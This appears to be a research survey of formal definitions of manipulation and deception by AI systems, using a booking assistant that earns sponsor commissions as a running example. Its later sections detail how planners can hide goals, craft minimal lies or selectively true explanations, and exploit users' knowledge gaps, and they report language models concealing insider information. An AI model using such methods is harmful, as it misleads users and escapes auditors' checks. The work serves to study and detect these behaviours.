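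Ashton considers an unreliable bomb, so the deaths are far from certain when the bomber plants it. The bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because the bomber intends the explosion and they are almost certain if it happens. Similarly, a recommendation has only a 20% chance of leading to the user's loss, but the loss is certain if the sale the assistant intends goes through. The assistant therefore obliquely intends the loss, provided its model of the world includes the cheaper fare.

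Ashton's definition of direct intent is harder to defend. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The agent counts as aiming at the result if some alternative was foreseeably less likely to cause it. Ashton argues that courts already infer aims this way because they can't observe a defendant's thoughts. Taken literally, though, the rule makes the user's loss directly intended too, since recommending the cheap flight would have avoided it. It would also imply that people who go to the dentist with a toothache aim at the pain of the extraction, although Ashton uses that pain as an example of oblique intent.

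Applying most of these definitions requires knowing what the system is maximising, and a deployer may keep that secret. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), also by Ashton, adds oblique intent to the counterfactual approach without having to know the agent's utility function.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. In one of their examples, a program learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept running right, so it had never intended to get the coin.

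They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4 in a few conversations. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Getting the user to seek help therefore seems to have been part of the first answer's purpose.

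The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made the model put more weight on avoiding harm.

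An auditor of the booking assistant would face the same difficulty. The auditor could tell the assistant that the sponsor will pay the commission whichever flight the user buys. If the assistant then recommended the cheap flight, the commission would appear to be why it had recommended the other one. But the message might also have made the assistant more careful by bringing up a conflict of interest.

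A rule against intentional manipulation is hard to enforce because researchers disagree about how to measure intent. But a definition that leaves out intent would also count accidents as manipulation. For example, a system that tries random actions while learning may once happen to influence a user in a covert, harmful and profitable way. Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to call this manipulation. They stress that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

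### Concealment as part of the aim

These causal definitions of intention don't mention concealment, but *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) defines manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from them. "BIAT" is short for "bring it about that".

Their definition uses modal logic, which adds operators such as "it is necessary that" or "Ann knows that" to ordinary logic. With *a* for the assistant, *u* for the user and *p* for any statement, the operators are:

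- Kᵤ p: the user knows that p.
- Bᵤ p: the user believes that p.
- Eₐ p: the assistant's actions lead to p, deliberately or not.
- Eᵈₐ p: the assistant deliberately brings about p.

Leturc and Bonnet use separate operators for actions and deliberate effects because actions can have side effects. If someone crashes a car on purpose for the insurance and a person dies, the driver's actions led to the death, but they deny that the driver deliberately killed anyone. Similarly, the user's $700 loss in the booking example would be an effect of the assistant's actions, but not a deliberate one.

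If p is the statement that the user has a ticket for the expensive flight, the core of their formula for manipulation is:

Eᵈₐ (Eᵤ p ∧ ¬Kᵤ Eᵈₐ Eᵤ p)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the assistant deliberately ensures both that the user's actions lead to the purchase and that the user does not know the assistant deliberately ensured this. The full formula allows for other things the manipulator is deliberately doing at the same time.

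Small changes to the formula define other forms of manipulation. Replacing Eᵤ with Eᵈᵤ means the user acts deliberately. Replacing "know" with "believe" requires more thorough concealment, because it excludes cases where the user suspects the assistant's purpose without knowing it. Putting "not" before Eᵤ describes an assistant that secretly stops a user from doing something, such as comparing prices on another site.

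Leturc and Bonnet give the example of an online seller who tells a customer to trust the product's quality and adds that the customer is free to check. In one possible situation, the seller is building trust to make the sale. In another, the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller did not deliberately influence the purchase. The customer can't tell these situations apart and so does not know about the influence. In the first situation, the seller also deliberately causes this ignorance, so the seller is manipulating the customer.

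The logic can express what the user knows about the assistant's aims, and can make the user's knowledge or ignorance one of those aims. A causal diagram could include a node for "the user suspects a commission", which the assistant might have an incentive to control, but the diagram would not connect that suspicion to the assistant's actual aims. The logic can also distinguish concealment from simple ignorance. If a deployer never thought to mention its commission, users may not know about it, but the deployer has not concealed it in Leturc and Bonnet's sense.

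The logic leaves out probability and utility, so it can't express that a recommendation sways 20 users in 100. It also can't be used to discover which of a system's effects are deliberate, so the modeller has to specify them. One of its axioms is that agents always know what they are and are not deliberately doing, a strong assumption even for people.

Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion is too broad. They describe coercion as open influence by means of pressure, but the formula requires only that one agent deliberately gets another to do something deliberately and makes sure the other knows this. Under this formula, an airline coerces customers if it sells them a flight through an advertisement and makes sure they know that the advertisement is meant to sell it.

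### Measuring covertness and harm

Covertness in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense is a matter of degree and does not require deliberate concealment. The simplest way to measure it is to ask users whether they noticed a system's influence, but they may be wrong about how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict what it will do. It is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Someone may know that a booking site earns commissions without knowing which flight pays one, or may not realise that a program is choosing the flights at all.

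Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness, because they class any influence a person knows about as either persuasion or coercion. But the father whose guilt trip keeps his daughter away from New York neither persuades nor coerces her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman also cite guilt trips in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), and conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails in some cases.

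To measure harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition by Richens and co-authors, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The difficulty is deciding what would have happened instead. If the assistant would otherwise have recommended the cheap flight, recommending the expensive one cost the user $700. But if the user would otherwise have stayed at home, and the trip is worth $2,000 to them, they are $700 better off. If they would have found only the expensive flight by themselves, the recommendation made no difference. (For influence on what people want, some researchers use an estimate of how their preferences would have changed without the system.)

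Any baseline involves a judgement about which changes in a person are acceptable. A definition that leaves out harm still needs this judgement, because if all intentional influence counted as manipulation, a maths tutor would be manipulating their students. Carroll and colleagues note that a student can meaningfully consent to such influence, which suggests that consent might partly replace harm as a criterion for distinguishing manipulation from acceptable influence.

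### Definitions for language models

Kenton and colleagues (2021) deliberately leave intent out of their definition of manipulation in *Alignment of Language Agents*. Under their definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person responds to its output in a way that benefits the agent, and the agent bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state, or put them under pressure. They argue that benefit is easier to establish for a program than for a person because a program's objective function is often available.

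If the booking assistant's objective is commission, and a user buys the expensive flight because they wrongly think the cheap one makes more stops, the assistant has manipulated them under this definition, whether or not it planned the error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions. The condition about deliberation is also a problem because, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, people often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and this is seldom manipulation.

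Franklin and colleagues use a definition from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly. Ward and colleagues say the meaning of "as if" is unclear, which is one reason they developed their behavioural test.

Some work from 2026 uses verbal definitions of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. The definitions differ in which of the four conditions they require:

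| Definition | Benefit or incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Only as impaired reasoning, a faulty mental state or pressure |
| Franklin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leturc and Bonnet | No | Yes | Yes, and deliberate | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | Yes, at least in part | No |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | No | Yes | No | Only as impaired reasoning |

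Suppose the booking assistant admits that it earns a commission and tells the user that its developers will lose their jobs unless people buy the expensive flight. The user sees what the assistant is doing, feels guilty and buys the flight. This would not be manipulation under the three definitions that require covertness, but it would be under Kenton and colleagues' definition if the guilt is out of proportion to the situation.

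*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, replaces a general definition with rules for 15 strategies. Some rules compare a model's private reasoning with its reply to the user. For example, a model commits "fabrication" if its reasoning contains no solid evidence or source for a claim but its reply supports the claim with specific false data. Such rules are much easier to apply than a theory of intention. But a rule that relies on private reasoning as evidence of a plan can detect only plans that the model writes down. The fabrication rule also requires false data, so it would miss an assistant that steers the user with a well-chosen question or a true but selective reason.

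## Formal definitions of deception, and plans designed to mislead

The usual definition of deception refers to intentions and beliefs. It is hard to apply to a booking assistant because researchers disagree about whether programs have beliefs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) avoids this dispute by defining belief and intention entirely in terms of behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tries out the definition in two small games.

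### Reading beliefs off behaviour

The definition uses a structural causal game, which is a causal influence diagram with more than one agent, each with its own decisions and utility. The game gives the probabilities of every variable except the decisions, which depend on the agents' policies. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Suppose a user buys the $1,300 flight, but would have bought the $600 one if they had seen that it also makes only one stop. By this definition, the user believes the $600 flight makes more stops. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that if an agent would act the same way in both cases, its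 behaviour reveals no belief about φ.

Intention keeps its earlier meaning: some other policy would serve the agent at least as well if the outcome were guaranteed. Agent S then deceives agent T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

### A weak army stands its ground

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defending army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows its own strength, but the attacker doesn't. The defender either stands its ground or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

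The defender scores 2 if the attacker stays away. It also scores 1 for doing what suits its type, which is standing its ground if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak defender's possible scores are therefore:

| | Attacker stays away | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stands its ground | 2 | 0 |
| Retreats | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the defender always stands its ground, and the attacker attacks only an army that retreats. A weak defender scores 2 by standing its ground, whereas it would be attacked and score 1 if it retreated. The attacker does best to stay away from an army that stands its ground, because nine in ten such armies are strong.

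When the defender is weak, all three conditions hold:

- **Intention.** If the attacker were certain to stay away, a weak defender would do better to retreat, scoring 3 instead of 2. It stands its ground only to prevent the attack, so it intentionally causes the attacker's decision.
- **False belief.** The attacker would stay away if it had observed a strong army, and would attack if it had observed a weak one. It stays away, so it believes that the army is strong, which is false.
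- **Disbelief.** The defender has observed that it is weak, so it does not believe that it is strong.

The deception pays only slightly. The defender averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 if it retreated whenever it was weak.

The example also shows how little the definition requires for a belief. Strong and weak armies both stand their ground, so seeing an army do so leaves the attacker's estimate that it is strong at 90%. The attacker may know that one army in ten is bluffing, but it still counts as deceived whenever it faces a bluffing army, because the definition does not distinguish between acting on good odds and being convinced. Likewise, a user who knows that a tenth of a site's recommendations are paid for, and follows one anyway, could count as deceived if that recommendation was paid for.

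The defender also did not create the false belief, but only kept the attacker from finding out the truth. Some older definitions of deception cover this case. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews one in which deception includes causing someone to keep believing something false.

### Training a system not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception in training. One method, called path-specific objectives, removes the arrow in the causal diagram from the deceiver's decision to the target's. In the war game, a defender trained this way can gain only by doing what suits its type, so it learns to retreat when it is weak.

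The second game resembles a booking assistant that occasionally earns a commission. An adviser sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to a bettor, who tries to guess the one the adviser saw. The adviser earns something when the bettor is right, but one time in ten it earns more if the bettor picks the next number up (or 0, if the true number is 2). The adviser does best by lying on those occasions, and the bettor still does best by trusting it. Deleting the arrow stopped the lying, but the adviser learned nothing because it could earn only by influencing the bettor.

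The other method, shielding, starts from a policy already known to be honest. When training finds a policy that scores better, a program checks the new policy for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if the check finds none. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. These 2023 results are a proof of concept, because each game lasted one round, the target's policy never changed, and checking every situation would quickly become impractical in a larger problem.

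Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, moved to whole conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. They left intention out and measured how far a conversation moved the listener from the truth:

belief misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here φ marks each claim as true (1) or false (0), b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n statements, and ‖ ‖ adds up the differences. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the cheap flight makes extra stops, and an 80% chance after one remark from the assistant. If the flight makes no extra stops, the misalignment is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even if the remark was true.

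This measure matched the ratings of 20 human judges better than four alternatives, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.58 to 0.74. Across eight language models, Abdulhai and colleagues found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns without any instruction to deceive. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the house-selling task with a penalty for misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. It also scored lower on the sales task itself, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, though both of these sales scores varied widely between conversations.

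The measure counts honest mistakes as deception. The listeners were language models with no reason to suspect the speaker, so real buyers might have been harder to mislead.

### Choosing a path that hides its destination

A planner can mislead someone without telling them anything, because people infer goals from actions. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, give the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches the route. The controller assumes that travellers prefer cheap paths. For each possible goal g, the controller computes:

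cost difference = (cheapest cost from the current position to g) − (cheapest cost from the start to g)

The lower this number, the more likely g is to be the goal. For example, a traveller who has covered most of the shortest route to the station is probably going there.

A step is deceptive if some other goal looks at least as likely as the real one. Masters and Sardina call it simulation, or showing the false, when another goal looks more likely. Dissimulation, or hiding the real, also covers ties. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal always looks the most likely. The planner tries to get as close as possible to the real goal before reaching that point. In symbols, it maximises

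(cheapest cost from start to goal) − (cheapest cost from last deceptive point to goal)

and then prefers paths that give the goal away at fewer steps and cost less.

For example, a person might walk through a town of square blocks, where the length of a route is the number of blocks walked. In each pair of coordinates, the first number counts blocks east and the second counts blocks north. The walker starts at (3, 0), the real destination is at (6, 6) and a decoy is at (0, 6).

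| Path | Total cost | Blocks left after the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|
| East 3, north 6 | 9 | 9 |
| North 6, east 3 | 9 | 3 |
| West 3, north 6 to the decoy, then east 6 | 15 | 3 |

Walking east reveals the destination after one block, when the cost difference is 8 − 9 = −1 for the real destination and 10 − 9 = 1 for the decoy. Walking north keeps the two differences equal until (3, 6), where both are 3 − 9 = −6. The detour makes the decoy look more likely until the walker returns to the same corner.

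Masters and Sardina show that no path can remain deceptive once it is within a distance of (c + a − b) / 2 of the real goal, where a is the cost from the start to the real goal, b is the cost from the start to the decoy, and c is the cost between the real goal and the decoy. In this example, that distance is (6 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 3 blocks. With several decoys, the limit is the smallest of these distances.

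The walker can hide the destination in this town without taking a longer path, but hiding it usually requires one. On 50 problems based on video-game maps, the shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. The shortest-path method that stayed deceptive at every point tested before the limit averaged 248.7, about 15% more, while going to a decoy first averaged 375.2. A human observer who saw the walker pass the decoy without stopping would also realise that it wasn't the destination.

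Even ordinary shortest paths, which were not designed to mislead, counted as deceptive in 40% of cases halfway to the limit. "Deceptive" here describes how a path looks to an observer, whatever the reason for choosing it.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends the idea from routes to planning in general, which would include itineraries. Suppose an assistant books a hotel, an airport transfer and a flight, and only the flight has a sponsor. Booking a cheap hotel and a cheap transfer is consistent with trying to save the user money, but also with trying to maximise commission. If the assistant books the flight last, the user sees two reassuring choices before the sponsored one. Masters and Sardina's measure would not distinguish an accidental ordering from one the deployer chose for its effect. Masters and Sardina also assume an observer who doesn't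 expect deception, which is more realistic for someone new to a booking site than for a regular user.

### Plans that look the same from outside

Masters and Sardina's observer sees every step, so the deception has to end by the time the traveller arrives. It can last longer if the observer sees less. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, study an observer who can't always tell actions apart. The observer keeps a list of the states that the planner could be in. After each observation, it works out where every possible action could have led from those states and keeps only the resulting states that match what it observed.

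A plan is k-ambiguous if it reaches the true goal and the observer's final list is still compatible with at least k possible goals. Suppose the observer in the town sees only how far north the walker is. Walking north and then east looks exactly like walking north and then west. The plan is 2-ambiguous because the observer can't tell the real destination from the decoy even after the walker arrives.

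An observer who knows the planning algorithm might still find the goal by running the algorithm on each candidate and seeing which one reproduces the observations. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a defence in which the planner randomly selects a set of k goals that includes the true one, then randomly picks a member of the set to treat as the true goal. The planner runs the algorithm on the picked goal, but follows a plan that produces the same observations and reaches the true goal. If the goals are independent, even a perfectly rational observer can then identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k.

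Sometimes a planner is meant to reveal its goal to one observer and hide it from another. In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, a truck must deliver two of four packages, two of which are at each of two factories, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from the same factory, the friend knows which pair it is carrying, while the adversary still has six possibilities. The planner maximises the difference between the number of goals still possible from the adversary's view and the number still possible from the friend's. Similarly, a deployer may want to let a sponsor know that the assistant promotes its flight while hiding this from the user. The same recommendation can achieve both aims if only the sponsor receives a report of the commissions.

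Sreedharan and colleagues use "deception" only for making a decoy goal look more likely than the real one, and "obfuscation" for merely making several goals look possible. Under the definition for causal games, whether obfuscation counts as deception depends on how the observer responds. An observer who guards both possible destinations has no false belief. If the observer can guard only one and guesses the decoy, they count as believing it is the real destination, because they act as though it were. This is hard to accept for an observer who chose by tossing a coin.

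### True statements and silence

Under the causal definition, a true statement can deceive. When the booking assistant truthfully mentions that the expensive flight makes one stop, a user may wrongly infer that the cheap flight makes more. That false belief matters to the purchase, which the assistant intends. To check whether the assistant shares the belief, a tester could give it a timetable in which the cheap flight makes two stops. If the assistant then mentions the two stops, it was not acting before as though the cheap flight made more stops, and all three conditions hold.

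Deception may rely more often on true statements than on false ones. Starace and colleagues report that a game character built to deceive misled players through true statements and framing, rather than fabrication, in 95.8% of cases. Fact-checking would not expose this kind of deception. The detectors in *Telling FIBS* (2026) would also miss it, because they are designed to look for statements that a language model believes to be false and to exclude misleading truths.

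Silence can also meet the conditions. If a user wrongly believes that the cheap flight makes three stops, and the assistant doesn't correct the mistake in order to sell the expensive flight, it has deceived the user. But the definition doesn't require the assistant to know about the mistake, so an assistant that offers everyone the expensive flight in the same words would also count as deceiving the misinformed users. This seems too broad.

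*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests whether models' preference for concealment depends on what the listener already knows. Two language models played a trader who had used a secret tip and then had to tell a manager whether they had received non-public information. In one version the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead anyone. When the question was worded positively, the preference for concealment was higher if the manager didn't know than if the manager did, by 59 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 25 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. When it was worded negatively, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point. The manager's ignorance affected what the models preferred to say, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question.

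An auditor could similarly tell the booking assistant that the user has already seen both timetables. If the assistant then stopped stressing the single stop, the user's likely mistake was probably part of the reason it mentioned the stop.

### Systems without stable beliefs

A language model may not have a settled view to conceal. Shkolnikov told the same models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run was identical up to that question, so there had been no choice to remember. When the prompt had named the secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. A model's later account of what it thought is therefore weak evidence of what it thought at the time, though it can reliably use information in its prompt. The booking assistant can have the fares in its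 prompt, but it may not have an opinion about which airline is nicer until someone asks.

The causal definition requires only that the deceiver not believe φ, so a system with no belief about φ can still deceive. Suppose a chatbot calls the sponsor's airline more reliable regardless of the data. Its behaviour reveals no belief about reliability, but if it makes the claim to get the sale, it deceives a user who is wrongly convinced. Whether such a system deceives therefore depends mainly on its intent. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but it does not intend to deceive, because the coins would fall the same way whatever the listener went on to believe.

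Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) also drop intention from their definition in *AI Deception*. They say a system behaves deceptively if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals. This definition is easier to apply to a deployed product and suits a regulator concerned with the effects on users. It doesn't show whether the system would behave differently if users already knew the truth, which Shkolnikov's test is meant to show.

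### Where deception and manipulation come apart

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions.

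The assistant's guilt trip about its developers' jobs is manipulative without being deceptive if the jobs are at risk and the user would have chosen the cheap flight after thinking it over. If the assistant instead falsely says that the expensive flight has sold out, and the user buys the cheap one, as they would have done with full information, the lie is deceptive but not manipulative under Tarsney's definition. It would be both under the trickery account of manipulation.

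In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2020) distinguishes deception from manipulation by defining it narrowly as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood. The weak army in the war game might not meet this definition, since the attacker already thought it was probably strong. Cohen also argues that deception is normally morally worse than manipulation, which is often permissible. For a booking site, the size of the user's loss may matter more than whether the site deceived or manipulated them, since the user who felt guilty lost $700 while the user who heard the lie lost nothing.

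## How a planner's explanation of its plan becomes a lie

A route can mislead someone who only watches it. Users who doubt a plan will usually ask why the planner chose it, and the answer changes what they believe. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out that the best available plan can still look foolish to someone with different beliefs about the task. Their planner explains a plan by correcting those beliefs until the plan looks best to the user too.

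One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger thinks that tucking the arm wastes a step. Telling the user only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right.

### Finding the smallest correction

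The problem is formally a tuple ⟨π\*, ⟨Mᴿ, Mᴴ⟩⟩, where π\* is the plan, Mᴿ is the planner's model (R for robot) and Mᴴ is the user's mental model (H for human). Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the lowest-cost valid plan in M. The plan is optimal in the planner's model, so C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ). It puzzles the user because it is not optimal in the user's model, where C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ). A complete explanation is a set of updates that turns Mᴴ into a model M′ in which the plan is optimal, so C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′).

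To find an explanation, the planner writes each model as a list of simple facts, such as the cost of an action or one of its preconditions. It then changes the user's list one fact at a time. After each change, it looks for the lowest-cost plan in the changed model and stops if no plan costs less than π\*. The search tries single changes before pairs and pairs before triples, so the first explanation it finds is the smallest.

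To keep the explanation honest, the search may add a fact to the user's list only if the planner's list contains it, and may delete a fact only if the planner's list lacks it. Every update therefore brings the user's list closer to the planner's. The explanation can still be false if the planner's list is wrong, but it can't contradict that list.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, state the same rule in logic by requiring an explanation to be a subset of the system's own knowledge base. They contrast this with the older notion of abductive explanation, which only has to be consistent with a set of beliefs and imply the conclusion. A well-chosen lie meets this weaker requirement if the beliefs are the user's.

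### An honest explanation of the $1,300 flight

Suppose the user knows that the two flights to Mumbai differ only in price. In the user's mental model, the tickets cost $600 and $1,300. The deployer's planner counts $200 of handling expense less any commission, so its costs are $200 and $70. The models differ only in these costs, so the only true updates available are corrections to them. Correcting the cheap flight's cost to $200 still leaves it cheaper than the $1,300 flight, but correcting the expensive flight's cost to $70 makes it cheaper than the $600 flight. The smallest true explanation for choosing the expensive flight is therefore that selling the ticket costs the company only $70, because the airline pays it a $130 commission.

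A user who hears this will understand the recommendation and presumably buy the other ticket, because they have learned about the deployer's costs and their own haven't changed. The difference between the two sets of costs hardly matters with Fetch, because the robot's goal is to move the block safely and the person watching wants that too.

In their book on explainable planning, Sreedharan and colleagues say that when the user carries out the plan separately, the system should base its explanation on what it believes to be the true model of the user's task. In that model, the tickets cost $600 and $1,300, so the expensive flight is not optimal and no true update can make it so.

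### Dropping the rule

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* relaxes, in stages, the rule that a planner's explanation must be true. In its example, Dave, a supervisor, asks a robot inside a damaged building for a photograph of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route through the pump room, although Dave's blueprint shows a direct way from the engine room. Rubble in two places makes the robot's route the best one, and the robot has to mention both places to justify it truthfully. It could instead say that no door connects the engine room to the pool, or that rubble blocks that door. Both statements are false, but either one makes the route look optimal with only one change to Dave's blueprint.

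The planner produces the claim about the missing door by running the same search with an empty model as its target instead of its own, so that it can only deny things. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the result a lie of omission because it removes something from the model, though most people would call it a false statement. The claim about rubble at the door is a lie of commission, which adds something to the model, and the search for it can target any model built from facts in the two lists. The same claim can be either kind of lie, depending on how the programmer wrote the facts down.

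A planner could also invent things that appear in neither list. The paper suggests borrowing from programs that generate stories, which use a dictionary of related words to think up plausible new actions. (Its own example is less plausible: the robot warns Dave of a Wumpus, a monster from an old computer game.)

The last stage removes the planner's model altogether, leaving the "persuasion process" ⟨Mᴴ, π⟩. This process takes the user's mental model and any plan, however bad, and returns a changed mental model in which that plan is optimal. If π is the $1,300 flight, the update "the cheap flight has sold out" is enough, because it leaves π as the only valid plan.

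In the damaged building, the lie had the advantage of being shorter than the truth. In the booking example, lying and disclosing the commission each take one update, but the lie gets the user to buy the ticket.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a lying planner has far more possibilities to search than an honest one. If two models differ in ten facts, an honest planner has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models to search. If each model contains 20 facts, a lying planner could have up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. They conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier. That conclusion seems too optimistic, because these counts are worst cases and a search stops at its first success. The search for a lie about the pool could stop after one update, while the search for the truth needed two.

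They also stress that these lies don't happen by accident, because someone has to program them. That is true of a planner that works from an explicit list of facts. But a chatbot running on a language model usually has no such list to check its reasons against, so a deployer can tell it to promote a flight and get a false reason without removing any safeguard.

### Minimal explanations and the beliefs they leave alone

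Even a search limited to true explanations leaves most of a user's mistakes in place. Chakraborti and colleagues tested one on a standard stacking puzzle in which the user's model differed from the planner's in ten facts. The smallest explanations contained two or three of those facts, so the user stayed wrong about seven or eight. People often want a partial explanation like this, and physics teachers do something similar when they teach Newton before Einstein.

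But a mistake left in the user's model can cause trouble later. Dave accepts the true explanation about the rubble, then notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to add that rubble blocks that route too. To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a monotonic explanation, after which the plan still looks optimal to the user however many more facts they learn from the planner's model. In the stacking puzzle, the smallest monotonic explanations contained three to five facts.

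The difference matters more when the planner's interests conflict with the user's. Suppose the user can't see how many stops either flight makes, assumes both make two, and would pay $800 to avoid a second stop. Both flights actually make one stop. The assistant truthfully says that the expensive flight makes only one stop.

| Cost as the user sees it | Cheap flight | Expensive flight |
|---|---|---|
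| Before any explanation | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| After hearing that the expensive flight makes one stop | $1,400 | $1,300 |
| After also hearing that the cheap flight makes one stop | $600 | $1,300 |

A single true update has made the expensive flight look optimal without breaking any rule of the search. Disclosing the commission would also have taken one update, so the algorithm's preference for small explanations doesn't favor either one, but the deployer has a reason to choose the first. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether a system may exploit people's preferences among explanations to produce "preferred" ones, and leave the question open. They also describe a variant in which the system questions users to find gaps in their knowledge, then uses those gaps to shorten its explanation. A booking assistant could use the same questions to identify which fact to withhold.

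Requiring monotonic explanations would prevent this trick. If the user learned everything about the two flights except the commission, the cheap one would still be the better choice, so any monotonic explanation of the expensive flight has to include the commission. But the requirement is too strict to define honesty. The explanation that Fetch must tuck its arm to move isn't monotonic either, because the plan looks wrong again if the user learns that Fetch must also crouch but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Nobody would call that explanation a lie, because further facts about the robot would show that the plan is right, whereas further facts about the flights would only confirm that the user should have bought the cheap ticket.

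### Reasons the planner never used

Most explanations of a plan don't describe how the planner found it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) observe in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that a plan's properties, such as optimality, don't depend on the method that produced it. A traveller who wants to know whether a route is the shortest needs a proof and has little use for a record of the search.

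Sreedharan and colleagues nevertheless grant that after-the-fact reasons could be called a kind of lie if the system never used the model it describes. Whether they are depends on what the user was asking. Suppose the expensive flight really did have more legroom, and the assistant said so, although its planner had looked only at commissions. The statement would be true, and perhaps even a good reason to buy the ticket. But a user who asks an adviser "why this one?" normally also wants to know what the adviser was trying to achieve. The answer about legroom suggests that the assistant had compared the flights on the user's behalf. The user might then trust its next recommendation too, even though the sponsor's seats could be the cramped ones that time.

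### Explaining until the user is satisfied

Model reconciliation assumes that the planner knows the user's mental model, which it rarely does. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) replace that model with a prediction of the user's reaction. They show people messages about a robot and ask whether each of its steps then makes sense. A program learns from the answers which messages will remove a similar user's confusion, and chooses the set that should work with the least communication.

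Every message in this method still comes from the robot's actual model, but the prediction determines which truths the user hears, so the method can already favour comfortable ones. If a deployer added false messages to the pool, the program would select them whenever they satisfied people more easily, and the people rating the robot's steps would have no way to object.

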